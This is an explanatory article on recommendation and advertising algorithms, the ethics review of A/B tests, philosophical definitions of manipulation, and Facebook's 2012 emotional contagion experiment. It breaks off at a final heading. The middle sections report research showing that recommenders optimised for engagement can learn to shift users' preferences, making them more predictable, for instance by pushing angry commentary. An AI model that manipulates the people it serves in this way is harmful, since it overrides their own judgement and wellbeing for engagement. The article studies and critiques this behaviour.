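# Ethical oversight of recommendation and advertising algorithms, and businesses that profit from psychological manipulation

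## How recommendation and advertising systems work, and what ethical review means

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item in a large collection and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, music and video services, news apps and online shops, and closely related software picks the adverts that appear among the posts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, so users see items as soon as they open the app, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out. Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and Threads) had 3.64 billion daily users between them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026).

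Most large social media services make their money from advertising, which gives their owners a reason to care how long people stay and what they click on. People have long disagreed about whether anybody properly checks the effects on users and whether the business would survive without manipulating them. Both disputes depend on how the software works and how companies earn revenue from users' attention.

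### From a pool of posts to a feed

A large platform can hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for an elaborate model to score each time somebody opens an app. Designers therefore use a fast first stage to retrieve a shortlist and a slower second stage to rank it (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026).

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed public example. It released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, as the trade news site PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, the system draws candidate posts from the recent posts of accounts the user follows and from the rest of the site. To search the rest of the site, a pair of neural networks converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the posts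 whose lists best match the user's. It measures the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains an older version of the same idea, in which one number for a film might record where it falls between comedy and drama, and the corresponding number for a user might record which of the two that person prefers and how strongly. In practice, nobody assigns these meanings, and the software finds whatever numbers best fit past behaviour.

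Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. For each post that remains, a second model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions. They include liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering over the post and following its author, but also blocking, muting and reporting. A simple sum turns these predictions into one score:

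score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action i on this post, and wᵢ is a weight that the company chooses. At X, likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The description gives no values for them, but invented ones are enough to show how much they matter. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −50:

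| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply has weight 10 | Score if a reply has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.175 | 0.095 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.290 | 0.050 |

Post B, perhaps one that starts arguments, ranks highest under the first set of weights but not under the second. The predictions about the user are the same in both columns, and only the value the company assigns to a reply has changed.

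The system sorts the posts by score, marks down repeated posts by the same author, removes spam and gore, and shows the top posts. A separate module places the adverts. The user's reactions then become new training data, and De Pasquale and colleagues regard this feedback loop as the source of much of the trouble with these systems. People can react only to what the system has shown them, and they pay more attention to the posts at the top, whether or not those are relevant. So the next model's training data partly reflects the previous model's choices, and small distortions can grow.

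Engagement-based ranking orders items by predicted engagement, which is measured through behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and makes no predictions. Engagement-based ranking captures dissatisfaction mostly when users express it, for example by blocking or reporting an account. If someone scrolls for an hour and later regrets it but doesn't block or report anyone, their data looks much like a satisfied user's.

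### How a test decides which version ships

Engineers constantly propose changes to models, weights and designs, and large platforms use A/B tests to decide on many of them. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one the current version and the other the changed version, and compares their behaviour after days or weeks. Because assignment is random, the groups differ, on average, only in the version they received, so any difference too large to be chance is an effect of the change. With millions of people in each group, a company can detect effects of a fraction of one percent.

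The company ships the change if it raises the main metric without visibly harming a few others that the company watches. A team might train its model to predict replies or "meaningful" contact, but if managers approve launches based on time spent, the versions that survive are the ones that increase time spent. Twenty launches that each increase it by half a percent increase it by more than ten percent in total (1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105), even if no engineer set out to keep people in the app. The launch metric is in effect what the company optimises for. Gamba and colleagues call choosing such a metric "a political choice embedded in a loss function" (a loss function is the formula that a model's training tries to minimise).

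A/B tests also predictably miss some effects. A two-week test cannot detect the effects of a year of use, and De Pasquale and colleagues note that sparse data and delayed feedback make long-term outcomes hard to optimise even for designers who want to. A change that makes one percent of users much worse off and leaves the rest unaffected may barely move the average, so the harm could go unnoticed unless someone looks at that group separately.

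### How time becomes revenue

An advertising-funded service earns, roughly:

revenue = users × minutes per user × adverts per minute × price per advert

If an app shows one advert a minute and earns half a cent from each, a person who uses it for 30 minutes a day brings in 15 cents a day. If a better feed keeps that person for 33 minutes, they bring in 16.5 cents. Across a billion users, the extra 1.5 cents comes to $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year.

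Those numbers are made up, but they are close to real ones. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion, or about 98 percent, came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertising revenue for the quarter was about $17 for each of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users, or 19 cents a day. The number of adverts shown rose by 10 percent on the year before and the average price by 14 percent, and 1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25, which matches the reported 26 percent growth in advertising revenue to within rounding. In the previous quarter, the number of adverts grew faster than the price, by 14 percent compared with 12 percent, according to Meta's second-quarter results (2026).

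Advertising revenue depends on more than how long users stay. A company can show more adverts without anyone staying longer, by gaining users or adding advert slots. An automatic auction sets the price of each advert, and advertisers will pay more if the adverts lead to sales, so predicting who will buy can be worth as much as holding attention. Stray and colleagues add that platforms often use separate recommenders for content and adverts, each with its own objective. The feed generates the viewing time that the advertising system sells. EconoTimes reports that Meta said AI had helped with both tasks, though the company did not specify how much of the growth came from it.

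A subscriber who pays $12 a month, by contrast, pays the same whether they watch for 30 minutes a day or 33, so the company's revenue changes only when someone joins or cancels. Subscription services must therefore maximise retention. Stray and colleagues observe that current recommender designs are poor at this because retention is a long-term outcome. If heavy viewers cancel less often, a subscription company also has a reason to increase viewing, but an extra hour earns it nothing directly, and an hour that the subscriber resents may lead them to cancel.

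### What review means in research

Ethical review has a settled meaning in one field, research on human subjects. In 1974 the United States set up a national commission to identify the principles that should guide such research. The commission presented its conclusions in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. The commission cited abuses including the Tuskegee study, in which investigators withheld effective syphilis treatment from poor black men to avoid interrupting the project.

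The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to, such as children. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and the commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate. Informed consent follows from respect for persons, and requires that subjects receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence.

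A federal regulation known as the Common Rule puts these principles into practice, mainly through institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve a study before it starts. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution, and it bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve a study, it must find that the investigators have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the investigators will seek informed consent where the rule requires it.

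Most changes to a commercial feed never come near such a board, for two reasons. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, which usually excludes a company testing its own product with its own money. The rule also defines research as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a company can say it only wanted to know which version of its app to ship. The funding limit matters more. For studies not backed by an agency that follows the rule, HHS's *Lesson 1*, a training course for researchers, states that "there is not a comprehensive set of regulations", though many institutions choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research. A company that pays for its own drug trial may still have to follow the Food and Drug Administration's rules on human subjects, because that agency regulates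 the product, but no federal agency has the same role for ranking systems.

So the law leaves out most A/B tests because of who funds them and for what purpose, not because anyone has judged them harmless. If anything, the commission's reasoning supports reviewing them. It contrasted research with "practice", meaning interventions designed solely to help an individual patient or client, and advised review for any activity with an element of research. An experiment on ten million users to find out whether a new ranking increases time spent is hardly practice in that sense.

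Extending IRB review to feeds might still leave long-term harms unexamined, because under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board following this rule could assess the risk to people during a two-week test, but arguably not the effects of showing the winning version to everyone for years.

### Who else could do the reviewing

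Several groups besides IRBs could review these systems. Research and safety teams inside the companies can see the most because they have the test results and data, but executives decide whether to act on their findings. Regulators can demand information and impose duties where the law allows. For instance, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. Independent auditors can check a company's compliance, and the DSA requires such audits for the largest platforms. Courts usually act after the harm has occurred, though they can force companies to hand over internal documents. Outside researchers can choose their own questions but often have little data.

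In *Layered oversight and scrutiny*, Mozilla, the foundation associated with the Firefox browser, argues that only the platforms know how their recommenders work and how they affect users, and that researchers who build their own data collection tools risk legal action. It recommends public documentation, access for vetted researchers and independent audits with published results. Mozilla was writing before the DSA's data access duties took effect, so its account is somewhat out of date for Europe. X's release of its code also partly weakens the claim that only platforms know how their recommenders work, since it shows how the parts fit together and includes a small pre-trained model. But outsiders would need the results of X's experiments to learn how the feed affects users.

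### Two claims and the companies' answer

Critics of the industry tend to make two claims together. The first is that review is inadequate because nobody who is both independent and well informed checks these systems while they are in use. The second is that the business depends on manipulation, which roughly means influence that gets around or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement (philosophers dispute the exact definition). Either claim could be true without the other. A closely supervised company, for example, could still make its money from compulsive use. The second claim is much harder to establish than it sounds, because it requires knowing how much revenue a company would lose if it stopped manipulating people, not just that its feed sometimes exploits them.

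The companies reply that people choose freely what to watch and when to leave, and that a business that made its users miserable would eventually lose them. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta told investors that its systems were delivering "higher quality and more relevant content", and that this had led to 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads. On the following quarter's call, it promised feeds that would help people improve their lives "in the ways that they want". De Pasquale and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the companies' view, arguing that giving up some short-term engagement for a healthier mix of content can pay off over time, partly because users stay satisfied.

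The weak point is the step from time to quality. Time spent goes up when people enjoy a feed, and it also goes up when they cannot put it down, so a rise of 5 percent cannot by itself tell the two apart. The argument from long-term profit is better, but it assumes that unhappy users leave, which is harder for somebody whose friends are all on the same network, and that the company can measure dissatisfaction early enough to respond to it. These things vary from one service and one period to another. Four questions bring out the differences:

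1. What did the system optimise? The metric that decided launches is usually better evidence of this than the company's public description of its aims.
2. Who profited? The company did in most cases, but advertisers and the people who made the content may have gained as well.
3. Who could see the evidence of harm? It matters whether the evidence existed at all, and whether it ever left the company.
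4. Who could change the system? The company always could, while a regulator or a court could do so only where the law gave it the power.

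## When influence by a learned system counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what exactly belongs in between. Most of them were also thinking of a person who manipulates deliberately, so their definitions don't transfer easily to software such as a recommendation feed.

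### What manipulation is

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. By this definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. Manipulators can do this by lying, but also by playing on someone's fears or tendency to follow the crowd. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't think manipulation is always wrong. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates the customers, perhaps for a good enough reason, while a nutrition label does not, because it works in the open and helps people think. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a version of this definition to conversational AI.

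Manipulation that the victim can see is an obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, a marketer who is an expert in behavioural targeting. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her even though nothing is hidden. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would depend on how alert the customer was. Susser and colleagues suggest that most such cases are failed attempts at covert manipulation, but this is hard to accept in Zaire's case because the adverts did make her doubt her decision.

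Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They choose a method because it is effective at getting someone to do, think or feel something, and they don't care whether it shows the person any reasons to do so. On this view, a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that arguments win votes is manipulating them. Many parents also manipulate their small children, and Klenk suspects that this is often fine.

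Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026) surveys the wider literature. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, if they worked as advertised. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Others see manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something irrelevant. This describes what Iago does to Othello but not nagging, which fits a third view, that manipulation is pressure short of coercion.

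An account that counts both trickery and pressure as manipulation has to explain what they have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and the victim of pressure acts against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will succeed and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that a case can have to varying degrees.

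### When nobody intends it

The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and interface designs and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as engagement. It could easily settle on something we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. This is a fair description of A/B testing at a large platform, and the definitions of manipulation give different answers about whether it counts.

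Susser and colleagues require intention, so on their definition an algorithm cannot manipulate anyone by itself, though a company can if its staff intend the effect. But the staff may know only that one version of the app increased the time people spent on it. If that version works by exploiting a weakness that neither the staff nor the users have noticed, then under this definition nobody has manipulated anybody. That is an awkward result for a definition meant to cover online influence.

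Some philosophers who define manipulation as trickery say the influencer must regard the belief or emotion it causes as faulty, and a ranking model doesn't hold such views. Others require only that the belief or emotion be faulty, and software can certainly cause false beliefs. Accounts based on pressure differ in a similar way. A notification that a user is about to lose a 200-day streak exerts the same pressure whether a designer wrote it or a test selected it, but some definitions of pressure also require deliberate calculation. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle's account likewise requires an agent who intends to influence.

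Klenk's original definition also required a manipulator who intentionally chooses a method. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces intention with function. In his example, YouTube's "watch next" feature, the influence on viewers is not accidental because what the system optimises explains it, and that explanation doesn't involve showing viewers a reason to watch. This version suits software best, but almost any system that optimises behaviour is indifferent in this sense, and Klenk himself lists the risk of including too much as an unsolved problem.

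A more modest option is to look for the fault in the people who run the system. Marcia Baron, cited in the Stanford entry, argues that someone can manipulate without meaning to mislead, if they aim to get another person to do something and are reckless about how. Managers who approve any feature that raises time spent, without asking how it does so, seem to fit this description. If their own researchers tell them that the increase comes from people who are struggling to stop, and they keep the feature, it is hard to call the effect unintended. On this approach, whether a company manipulates its users depends heavily on what its staff knew and when.

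### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists have tried to describe manipulation in terms they could in principle measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and shows that each is useful but problematic in a definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram with arrows leading from the system's choices to its reward. If a path runs through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to influence them. It may never act on that incentive, for lack of data or training. A system could also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so.

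On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. This definition involves no claim about minds. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over them. Intent in this sense requires much less than what Susser and colleagues have in mind, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it or how much of it would be enough for influence to count as manipulation.

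Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Surveys measure it badly because asking people whether an app changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. The app's engineers may not know how it changed people's behaviour either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the European ban on purposefully manipulative techniques, but warns that covertness is a proxy for manipulation that sometimes misleads.

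Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise. For a recommender, the baseline could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no app at all, and people's tastes and opinions change anyway. Even with an agreed baseline, somebody must judge whether a shift in, say, political views is a harm. But a definition of manipulation that left out harm would wrongly include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to change what students believe. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, though they admit that the platform may not like the answers.

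### Why a recommender might change its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the best solution for a system designed to get clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*). He claimed that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, though he allowed that committed centrists might also reliably click on certain content.

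Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its user base more predictable, which it could do by changing what people like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

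An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. Suppose 100 people visit an app twice and see one post each time. On the first visit, 50 would click on local news and 40 on angry political commentary. If they see the commentary, they develop a taste for it, and on the second visit 80 would click on commentary and only 30 on local news. If they see local news first, their preferences stay the same.

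| First post | Second post | Clicks, first visit | Clicks, second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | Local news | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Local news | Commentary | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Commentary | Local news | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Commentary | Commentary | 40 | 80 | 120 |

A system that maximises only the next click compares 50 with 40 and shows local news. It faces the same choice on the second visit and ends up with 100 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks shows commentary both times, giving up ten clicks at first to gain thirty later. Writing a₁ and a₂ for the two posts, the objectives are:

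next click: c₁(a₁)

total clicks: c₁(a₁) + c₂(a₂, a₁)

The first post affects the second visit's clicks, c₂, only by changing people's taste. The next-click objective doesn't count this effect, so the system gains nothing by changing anyone's taste. It can still do so by accident. If 60 people had been willing to click on commentary at the start, the next-click system would have shown it immediately and shifted their taste.

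Suppose the company runs an A/B test. Version A is the next-click system, and version B adds a bonus for posts that attract replies, which always puts the commentary first. Neither version plans ahead. If the test counts clicks on one visit, A wins by 50 to 40. If it follows the same people over both visits, B wins by 120 to 100 and the company ships it. The test has selected the version that changes people's taste, although no engineer asked for that and neither model represents it as a goal. With many such tests a year, the company would tend to accumulate changes that shift users' tastes profitably. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining and tuning could have this effect even on systems trained only for short-term metrics.

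Krueger and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. A learner that cooperated lost half a point in the current round and gained a full point in the next, so a learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Their basic learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still trained on immediate reward alone. Q-learning, a common learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without the outer loop, because its successive choices were correlated in its data. Training a system only on immediate reward therefore does not reliably prevent it from learning behavior that increases later reward.

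As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners among copies of the game, so that none could benefit from its own earlier sacrifice. The equivalent in the A/B test would be to reshuffle users between visits. Each version would then receive half of the people with the new taste. A would show them commentary because they would now click on it, and A would win by 115 to 100. Rotation worked well in the simple game, but not in their simulation of a news service.

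### What researchers have shown

In that news simulation, selecting recommenders for accuracy made users' interests change faster and further than they did without selection, and made the mix of users change faster too. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit drift. But Krueger and colleagues assumed in the simulation that seeing a topic always increases interest in it. Their result is about how selection affects drift, and it doesn't show how far real people's interests drift.

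*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders on simulated users whose choices became less random if their tastes moved to certain points. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender got only −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. They then penalised the long-term recommender for moving users away from their original tastes and from how they would have changed under random recommendations. Its score by original tastes rose to 6.21, while its engagement fell about 30 percent, to 5.28. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which optimising for long-term engagement would shift users' tastes, and they caution that real users may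 behave differently.

The evidence from deployed systems is much thinner. Carroll and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that changes to ranking can affect people's moods, beliefs and preferences. Companies have also had to demote clickbait and angry posts by hand. This would be expected if their systems had learned that such posts attract clicks, but it could also reflect what people want to read and what publishers supply. All of this could happen without a system that changes people now to get more clicks later. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference shift occurs in practice.

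It is also unclear how many real recommenders plan ahead. The 2022 paper cites work at YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning, a method that can optimise rewards over many steps, and reports significant gains in performance. De Pasquale and colleagues (2026) describe such recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. If they are right, preference shifts are more likely to come from selection through A/B tests than from planning by the model. Researchers would have to track people's tastes under different rankings for months to find out. Only the companies can easily do that, and they have little reason to publish embarrassing results.

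### Would ordinary advertising count too?

A definition of manipulation broad enough to include recommendation algorithms may also include most advertising and much of what charities, politicians and friends do. Philosophers were debating whether advertising manipulates people long before social media. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and Roger Crisp and Tom Beauchamp argued in the 1980s that adverts which don't inform can manipulate. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom does, and in 1997 Michael Phillips assembled evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

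Klenk can accept the broad result because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he points out that a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle also influences the driver, and that what matters is how people exert influence. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. This keeps the definition defensible but makes the accusation much weaker, because anyone who calls a feed manipulative in this neutral sense still has to show what is wrong with it.

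Susser and colleagues argue that online influence differs from older advertising. People see a billboard only when they drive past it, whereas a platform collects data on individuals' fears and circumstances, adjusts what it shows them in real time and learns from their reactions. Platforms can do things that older advertising could not, but how much more this lets them sway people is an empirical question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that any loss of autonomy also needs to be shown with evidence, because someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.

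Companies also argue that a feed has to put posts in some order and that every order influences people. The Stanford entry answers a similar argument about cafeteria layouts with an analogy. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job off the train as the doors close.

### Three cases

A false "almost sold out" notice is the easiest case. It plants a false belief and creates urgency that the facts don't justify, and the shop displays it because it increases sales, so it counts as manipulation whether that means trickery, hidden influence or indifference to reasons. But nobody may have intended to mislead if software generates hundreds of messages, tests them and keeps the one that sells most, without checking the stock. Susser and colleagues would need to find a person who meant to mislead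 before calling that notice manipulative, while Klenk would not. In practice, people usually design such dark patterns by hand, and lawmakers have written their own definitions of them.

Whether a personalised advert is manipulative depends on what the personalisation exploits. Someone who has been searching for running shoes and sees an advert for them learns about a product she may want, and can probably guess why she is seeing it. Susser and colleagues would not object to that, but they worry about a bank that uses the same technology to offer high-interest loans to people whose data suggest they are desperate. On Klenk's view, both adverts are manipulative if the system chose them purely by predicted sales. That seems too harsh for the shoe advert, unless calling it manipulative implies no blame.

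Infinite scroll, which loads more posts before the user reaches the end, is the hardest of the three. It isn't secret, although people may not notice that they have lost a natural place to stop. It doesn't rely on false claims or penalise anyone for leaving. Klenk would call it manipulative if its function is to keep people in the app, but a company could answer that it saves them from pressing "next page". Noggle's idea of an induced mistake fits better, since only people who keep scrolling against their own better judgement are making one. The same feature could therefore manipulate them without manipulating people who are enjoying themselves. Telling these users apart requires some record of what each wanted to do, which is why some researchers model users as having conflicting preferences.

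## Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment and the review of tests on users

In January 2012, Facebook ran an A/B test that measured the emotional tone of what its users wrote. The public learned about it in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the study. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to influence users' moods without asking them. The paper started a long argument about who should review such tests.

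### The experiment

By 2011, some studies had suggested that people felt worse after seeing their friends' cheerful posts. Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, explained in *Research at Facebook* (2014) that the company wanted to find out whether this was true. The opposite possibility was emotional contagion, in which people pick up the feelings that others express.

The test lasted a week and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained one from a list of negative words. Facebook withheld some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, a post of the kind being withheld had a 10 to 90 percent chance of not appearing, depending on the user's ID number. Withheld posts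 stayed on the pages of the friends who wrote them and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed.

Each experimental group needed its own control group because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 percent a negative one. Withholding a tenth of the positive posts removed 4.68 percent of all posts, so the matching control group lost 4.68 percent of its posts at random. Any difference between the two groups should then come from the emotional content and not from the shorter feed. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one update that week, and the researchers calculated what share of each person's words was positive and what share was negative.

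| Posts withheld | Change in positive words per thousand | Change in negative words per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Negative | +0.6 | −0.7 |

People normally used a little over 50 positive words and about 17 negative ones per thousand. The average participant who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. That effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.02). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated group would have a lower share of positive words than a random person from the control group about 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the test had no effect.

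Kramer and colleagues replied that small effects add up on a service as big as Facebook. They calculated that even an effect size (d) of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They reported 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but this looks like a mistake, because their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.01. The same calculation reproduces their other three effect sizes.

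The experiment changed how much people wrote more than it changed their tone, but this effect got much less attention. People wrote 3.3 percent fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts, and 0.3 percent fewer when it withheld negative ones. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Facebook's business depends on engagement, so a loss of 33 words per thousand matters more to the company than a change in the tone of one word per thousand.

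### Whether anyone's mood changed

Word counts are a crude measure of emotion. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* (The Atlantic, 2014) quotes the psychologist John Grohol, who pointed out that the software would count "happy" as a positive word in "I am not happy". It would also miss sarcasm. These errors affect the treated and control groups alike, so they are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

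The experiment gives weaker evidence about people's feelings than about the words they used. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may keep their own good news to themselves because it seems out of place, without feeling any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry alone could not explain why withholding negative posts made people use more positive words, but people adjusting their tone to fit in could produce the same pattern. The researchers cited evidence that word counts correlate with how people say they feel, but they didn't ask anyone in this experiment how they felt. They also reported only averages, which could hide a strong reaction in a few people who were already depressed.

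Facebook could also study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain in one city changed the emotional content of people's status messages there and of their friends' messages in cities where it wasn't raining. The study still relied on what people wrote. Kramer co-wrote it, and it was published three months before the PNAS paper. Schroepfer later conceded that Facebook should have considered non-experimental methods.

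### Who reviewed it

PNAS required approval from the authors' institutional review board (IRB) and confirmation that participants had given informed consent. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium, compares the accounts of what happened next, which are inconsistent.

Kramer said that Facebook had always considered its research carefully and had improved its internal review since 2012, but he didn't say who had reviewed this experiment. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, understood that Facebook had reviewed it "in some unspecified way".

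Cornell said its IRB had concluded that it didn't need to review the work because Hancock had seen only results, never user data, and so was not directly engaged in human research. According to the Atlantic, nobody consulted the board until the experiment was over. Cornell described the academics' early role as "initial discussions", but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If the paper is right, the board's reasoning looks weak, because someone who helps design an experiment on people shares responsibility for its effects on them, even if they never see the user data.

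Fiske told a journalist that the authors had indicated that Cornell's board had approved the study, and that she didn't think PNAS should second-guess it. The journal was relying on Cornell's board, but the board had decided only that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment by itself.

The paper relied for consent on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account. This hardly counts as consent by the standard of *The Belmont Report*, because users didn't know about the experiment and had no chance to refuse. The policy in force in January 2012 didn't mention research; Facebook added a reference to it that May.

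In July 2014, PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the paper. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. PNAS did not retract the paper.

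Review boards still use reasoning like Cornell's. For *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* (2024), researchers used Meta's advert-testing tool to compare messages about COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. A University of Texas board exempted the study and let it proceed without consent because the researchers would see only aggregate statistics. This restriction protects people's privacy but doesn't address how the messages might affect them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) recommends that researchers testing sensitive messages consider using a website they control, where they can ask for consent or explain the study afterwards.

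### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought that much of the criticism rested on a mistake she called the "A/B illusion". In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she argued that people are wrongly more suspicious of randomly assigning users to one of two versions than of giving everyone one version without testing it.

If a company could acceptably give everyone version A or give everyone version B, and nobody knows which is better, then assigning people at random gives each of them something the company could have given them anyway. They don't consent to the test, but they wouldn't have consented to a launch either. The only difference is that after the test somebody knows which version works better. *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015) quotes an article in which Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris pointed out that Facebook itself began as an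 untested way of sharing emotional information, with unknown effects on people's moods. If cheerful posts had been making users miserable, Facebook would have been doing that to everyone, and without research it might never have found out.

The argument applies only if both versions are acceptable and nobody knows that one is worse. It also assumes that the test measures something worth knowing. A hospital that compares two ways to prevent infections can count how many patients survive, but a team that compares two feeds may count only the minutes people spend on them. If the version that holds people longer is also worse for them, the company will choose it more confidently after the test than it would have by guessing.

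### Do people object to the test or to what it tests?

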